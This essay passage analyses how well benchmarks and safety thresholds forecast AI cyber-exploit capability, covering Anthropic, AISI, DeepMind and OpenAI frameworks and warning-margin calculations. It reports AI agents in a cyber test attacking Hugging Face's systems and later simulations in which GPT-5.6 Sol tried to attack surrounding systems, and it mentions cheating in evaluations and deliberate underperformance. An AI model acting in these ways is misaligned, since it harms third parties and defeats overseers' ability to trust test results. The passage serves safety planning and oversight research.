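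ExploitGym counts only complete exploits. Of its 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview successfully exploited 157 (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (1.7%). This tenfold gain measures the improvement better than the comparison of 181 successes with two, because both models attempted the same tasks under the same rules and had to use the intended bug.

If ExploitBench had existed in February, it would have given a useful warning. Evaluators would have seen that Opus 4.6 could take steps that earlier models couldn't, but still couldn't produce complete exploits. They could reasonably have concluded that a later model would produce them. But they wouldn't have known how hard the remaining steps were, so they couldn't have said whether this would take one new model or five.

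Cheng and colleagues also updated a third benchmark, which did have an earlier trend. It measures how much money a model could steal in a simulation from *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 1.1 months. Anthropic had expected the growth to level off eventually, but for later models the total doubled every 0.7 months. At that pace it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, which can't continue. The updated test has only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them, so the number of contracts exploited can't rise further.

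### Counting the steps of a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was already counting the steps models completed in a simulated attack before Mythos Preview appeared. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack, which targets a company network, takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of ten.

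An average of 16 steps is compatible with very different completion rates. Under the simple many-step formula, if an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². This equals 16 when p is about 0.953, which gives a 22% chance of finishing. Other patterns give the same average:

| Pattern over ten attempts | Average steps | Attempts finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
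| Every attempt stops after step 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Each step succeeds 95.3% of the time | 16 | About 2 |
| Five attempts fail at once and five finish | 16 | 5 |

Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. Under the simple formula, that would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is mild evidence that some steps were much harder than others.

The figures for Mythos Preview are also compatible with a bottleneck. Its three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Perhaps there was a hard stretch near the middle that Opus 4.6 couldn't get past and Mythos Preview sometimes could. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure, but if this is right, the success rate on that stretch would have been a better measure of progress than the total number of steps.

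So the step count would have supported a forecast that some later model would finish, but not that the next one would finish three times in ten. A forecaster would also have needed to choose a token budget, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

The result soon changed again without a new model release, when a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. It also finished three of ten attempts at a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had never completed.

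Near-complete success on one simulation is also weak evidence of success on a harder one. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing the 32-step attack on average. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run.

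### Doubling times that later models outran

AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. At 80% reliability and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

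AISI states that its curve is not a prediction, but people use doubling times to plan. A planner starting from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would have projected about 27 minutes six months later with a doubling time of 8 months, or about 39 minutes with one of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview arrived roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts more than eight hours.

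Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measures how much the fit depends on each existing model, but it doesn't test whether the next model will follow the same trend.

AISI also can't tell how far above the trend the new models are, because its longest task takes 12 hours and the models do so well on the long tasks that it can't find the task length at which they would begin to fail. The token limit affects the trend too. AISI later found that allowing more computing power per task changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes could be misleading.

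Other researchers had found faster growth than AISI's first estimate. In June 2025, Peters found that the horizon at 50% reliability was doubling about every five months and that the best models had reached six minutes (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). A later study by Lyptus Research put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The two studies roughly agree on the rate of growth but differ tenfold on the level. Lyptus put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about three hours, while Peters's trend would have given about 18 minutes by February 2026. This gap doesn't clearly show that his trend failed, because the studies used different tests and Peters allowed only one attempt per task.

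These figures allowed a rough forecast of exploit writing. Carlini and colleagues say that turning a publicly known bug into an exploit has typically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. To reach a 40-hour task, the horizon would have to grow about 13-fold from the three hours Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6. That would take 21 months at Lyptus's doubling time and 18 months at AISI's revised one, which puts the ability in the second half of 2027. The Firefox test left out some protections, which might have cut the work to 16 hours. Even then, the forecast date would be early 2027, but Mythos Preview passed the test by April 2026.

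## Safety plans that count on gradual progress

A safety team that expected AI models to write exploits in 2027 would not have had its protections ready in April 2026. Developers' safety plans depend heavily on predicting when models will gain such capabilities, because protections take time to build and developers don't want to build them years too early.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One of the plan's core assumptions is *approximate continuity*, the idea that as developers add computing power, research effort and data, the general abilities of AI systems will improve "fairly smoothly and predictably", with no large, sudden jumps relative to those inputs.

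Approximate continuity assumes that capability rises smoothly with research effort, not with calendar time. Suppose research effort doubles every year, and each doubling improves models by the same amount. If AI systems take over much of the research and effort starts doubling every month, models will improve as much in a month as they used to in a year. Capability still rises smoothly with effort, so the assumption holds, but a safety team has only a twelfth of the time to prepare for each new level. DeepMind accepts this and expects AI systems to do much of the safety work by then. The plan then works only if safety research speeds up about as much as capabilities research, which continuity doesn't guarantee.

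The definition also combines two claims, that progress will be smooth and that it will be predictable, and DeepMind needs both. If progress comes in small steps, its researchers can test each safety method on current models and find its flaws before models become much more capable. They can also concentrate on abilities that could plausibly arise soon, and leave far more powerful systems for later. But they need predictions to have protections ready on time. For example, DeepMind wants to improve its detection of misuse before models become good at cyberattacks, and to strengthen the isolated environments that hold models before the models can copy themselves out.

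DeepMind considers some surprises tolerable, as long as a model doesn't go from completely incapable to reliable in one step, surprises are rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and each sudden gain affects only a narrow ability. Less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and DeepMind acknowledges that at some point adequate protection becomes impractical.

### DeepMind's evidence for continuity

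One of DeepMind's four claims in support of the assumption is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Katja Grace and colleagues searched history for such jumps and found several, each equivalent to more than a century of earlier progress. They had to search so widely that they concluded the base rate was fairly low. DeepMind's explanation is that big problems divide into many smaller ones. If all of them need solving, the others still limit progress after a breakthrough on one. This argument is good for general capability but weaker for a skill that has only one part left to solve.

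DeepMind also claims that broad measures of capability rarely jump. It cites David Owen, who found that overall benchmark scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training compute rose tenfold. With that margin, a forecast of 45% could mean anything from 25% to 65%. Samir Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting the average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models trained with a twentieth of the compute. But Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of the individual tasks in Gadre's results followed a simple law. A safety team therefore can't learn much from a predictable average about the particular ability that worries it.

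DeepMind claims that performance on narrow abilities does jump, but almost never from chance to above 90% in one step. Its researchers found only a few jumps that large, including GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect. Both involved at least roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, which is unusual between one model and the next. Most of the other jumps the researchers found were no larger than 50 points.

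Anthropic's 2026 Firefox test is a difficult case for this claim. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at most about 1% of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview probably succeeded in 72%. The tests differed somewhat, but the gain was well over 50 percentage points. DeepMind argues that the worst risks require reliable performance because they involve carrying out complex plans. That seems right for a plan that allows only one attempt, but an attacker who can try an exploit privately until it works needs much less reliability.

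DeepMind finds the arguments for future jumps unconvincing. The one it takes most seriously is that a model's reasoning might become coherent enough to give it many new abilities at once. For instance, prompting a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is above a certain size. DeepMind replies that overall performance with such prompts still rises smoothly, and that other fields also have thresholds but rarely see sudden progress.

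DeepMind's researchers concede that even if a smoother score could have predicted past jumps, this may not support approximate continuity. Users care whether a model completes a task, and there may be no known way to predict that from the smoother score. The researchers add that releasing a model is one of the best ways to discover new abilities. Users notice success at whole tasks, so researchers may look for a smooth metric only after the jump. Relying on release to discover abilities is reasonable when they are useful, but it means discovering dangerous ones after users already have the model.

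### Christiano and Yudkowsky on advance notice

People were arguing about gradual progress long before language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces the dispute to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of part of their discussion, Christiano expected continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expected an abrupt change around human-level AI.

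Christiano's argument, which he had set out in an essay in 2018, has three steps:

1. Many people are trying to build AI systems that can do valuable things.
2. A slightly worse version of such a system is usually easier to build and almost as useful.
3. Someone will therefore build the worse version first, and its effects will give the rest of the world notice.

On this view, jumps are most likely where few people have been trying to improve performance. In 2021, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump, and asked him whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs, which developers had been improving intensively for decades.

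The best reply to Christiano is that a slightly worse version of an AI system is sometimes much less useful. For example, an exploit that is 90% finished gives an attacker no control over the program. Developers may have little reason to release the weaker version, and outsiders may not notice it. Even when they do, it can give them little warning. Opus 4.6, with its two Firefox exploits, was the kind of weaker version Christiano would expect, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a month after publishing those results.

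Yudkowsky argued that no one can tell from the smooth fall in a model's loss which abilities will arrive at which loss. Someone could predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know whether the model will be able to write a working exploit. Much of the evidence since 2021 supports him, because extrapolating chance-level scores doesn't reveal the loss at which an ability will appear.

Christiano's side has a good answer, which is that a safety team can test each new model directly instead of inferring its abilities from a loss curve. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the team will usually find a weak form of a dangerous ability before a strong one. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a stronger objection to long-range forecasts than to repeated testing. But repeated testing still depends on the steps between models being small, and a smooth loss curve doesn't show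 how large the steps in a particular ability will be.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based on other evaluations and on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated directly from its loss. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if only one could carry out a long attack, which is a strong reason to give the other evaluations at least as much weight.

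### Turning continuity into procedure

Many developers have published safety policies based on the idea that progress is gradual. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists several features these policies share. Developers say when they will test their models, which may be during training, before release and after release. They aim to bring out a model's full abilities in those tests, which is called *elicitation*. They also commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the right protections are in place.

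A developer usually can't test a dangerous outcome directly, such as a real attack on a power grid, so it tests the model on safer tasks that require similar skills. It then sets a warning threshold, a score at which it will investigate further or add protections. DeepMind describes this as mapping each dangerous level of capability to a concrete score. The threshold has to be below the dangerous level, because models may improve before the next test and users may get more out of a model than the testers did.

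OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber capability. A *zero-day* is a flaw that a program's maintainers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Have strong safeguards before release, and suitable security during development |
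| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores it set in advance. It calls these "indicative thresholds" because passing one means only that a model may have reached a capability level. Human experts can then investigate further, and a group of company leaders weighs all the evidence. OpenAI tries to test the strongest version of a model, with the best available tools and almost no refusals, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get the model to do. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a capability level, without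 waiting for a formal decision.

OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements, including the European Union's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk.

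### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In capture-the-flag exercises, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores on these exercises of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The November model was still below High, but OpenAI said in the model's system card that it expected models to cross that level "in the near future". By December the company was planning as though each new model could reach High.

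OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* system card reports that the next coding model stayed below High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. Outside testing in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* shows how cautious this decision was. The model did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark.

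This part of the process worked well. OpenAI made a public forecast, acted on the trend and added safeguards before it was sure they were necessary. The forecast is hard to score, though, because "the near future" is vague and nobody knows when a model crossed the High threshold.

About seven months later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted an expert who thought the models already met the Critical definition on a plain reading. The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and Fortune reported that such vague wording left room for dispute.

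On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. Astra took control far more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. These results are strong evidence of a very dangerous ability. Whether one browser and one operating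 system count as "many" critical systems is partly a matter of judgement.

The High level therefore gave OpenAI several months' notice that its models were becoming dangerous, but did not show when they would reach Critical. Astra probably already had that level of ability when the company raised the alarm. The alarm came before release, which mattered a great deal for outside users, but it left the company little or no time to protect its own training and testing.

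OpenAI's rules weren't fully ready either. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the same day that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

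### How wide a margin has to be

High and Critical are defined in words, so nobody can say exactly how far apart they are. A margin is easier to calculate for a number, such as a model's time horizon.

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and considers a horizon of eight hours dangerous. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/d) between tests. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, which gives a factor of 2^(3/8), or about 1.3. The developer could set its warning threshold at eight hours divided by 1.3, which is about 6 hours 10 minutes. A model just below the threshold at one test would reach the dangerous level around the time of the next test.

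Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated three months later. It would then grow 1.3-fold in about 1.8 months. A model just below the warning level would reach eight hours by then, and the developer wouldn't find out for another 1.2 months. The developer would have to test every 1.8 months to keep the same warning level, or use a margin of 1.56 to keep testing every three months.

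That margin covers growth between tests and nothing else. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI spent more than a month strengthening its systems before it restarted its largest run, so allowing a month for new safeguards is fairly optimistic. Suppose also that better tools could lengthen the horizon by half, and that the test might report a horizon a third below the true one. The factors multiply:

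| What the margin covers | Total margin | Warning level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months of growth | 1.56 | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| As above, plus a month to add safeguards | 1.80 | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| As above, plus better tools | 2.71 | 2 hours 57 minutes |
| As above, plus a test that reads a third too low | 4.06 | 1 hour 58 minutes |

A developer that wants to cover all of these has to act when models can do two-hour tasks. That is about nine and a half months before they can do eight-hour tasks if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or about 16 months if it doubles every 8 months. The developer would be paying for safeguards, and perhaps restricting useful models, for all that time. This is the burden DeepMind is referring to when it links unpredictable progress to wider margins.

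The calculation also assumes steady growth, but capability often arrives with a new model. If a developer finishes one model every six months, retesting the old one after three months reveals little about the next. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the average step from one model to the next is about 2.4-fold, and some steps will be larger. Testing copies of a model during training makes the steps smaller. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) proposes looking inside the model during training for signs that come before unsafe behaviour. Developers would need to know how far in advance such signs appear and how often they are false alarms, which researchers have so far measured mainly in very small networks.

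Warnings based on pass rates can need much wider margins than those based on time horizons. Suppose Anthropic had considered a 50% success rate on the Firefox test dangerous and set its warning at 10%, a fivefold margin. Opus 4.6 would have scored far below the warning, and Mythos Preview would have passed both levels at once. To give advance notice, the warning would have had to be set at about 1% or lower, or at the first success of any kind. For tasks like this one, where attackers can check their results and try again, even one success in several hundred attempts seems a good reason to start preparing.

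### Errors that a wider margin can't absorb

A wider margin helps with faster growth, noisy tests, slow responses and better tools, as long as the developer has some idea how large these effects could be. It doesn't help with a capability that nobody tests for, because there is no score to compare with the warning level. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if someone can build an evaluation for it. It puts some other worrying abilities, such as carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction, in a separate category for further research. That is probably the best a company can do with an ability it doesn't yet know how to measure, but it leaves these abilities without a threshold.

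A poor definition causes a similar problem. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on LessWrong points out that the High level depends on "automating" cyber operations. AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything, so a developer could set a very cautious warning for automation and still miss the danger.

Gains from new tools are manageable when the developer can estimate them, as in the table. An unexpected technique discovered after the test could produce a much larger gain. DeepMind is particularly concerned about techniques that outsiders discover and can use on models already in use, since many people would gain an untested ability at once. The LessWrong critic is less worried about misuse of models that a company runs on its own computers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and attract attention, and the company could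 then withdraw the model. This is Christiano's argument again, and it seems reasonable for many kinds of misuse. It doesn't apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

A model might also do worse in tests than in real use, perhaps deliberately. OpenAI's framework proposes either using tests that overcome this or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. A fixed margin is not enough if the model can hide most of its abilities.

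The attack on Hugging Face shows another gap, because the harm occurred during the test. A warning meant to delay a release can't prevent such harm, however early it comes. Prevention then depends on how well the developer isolates the model and what the model tends to do. OpenAI later simulated the test conditions, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, which was much better at hacking, never did.
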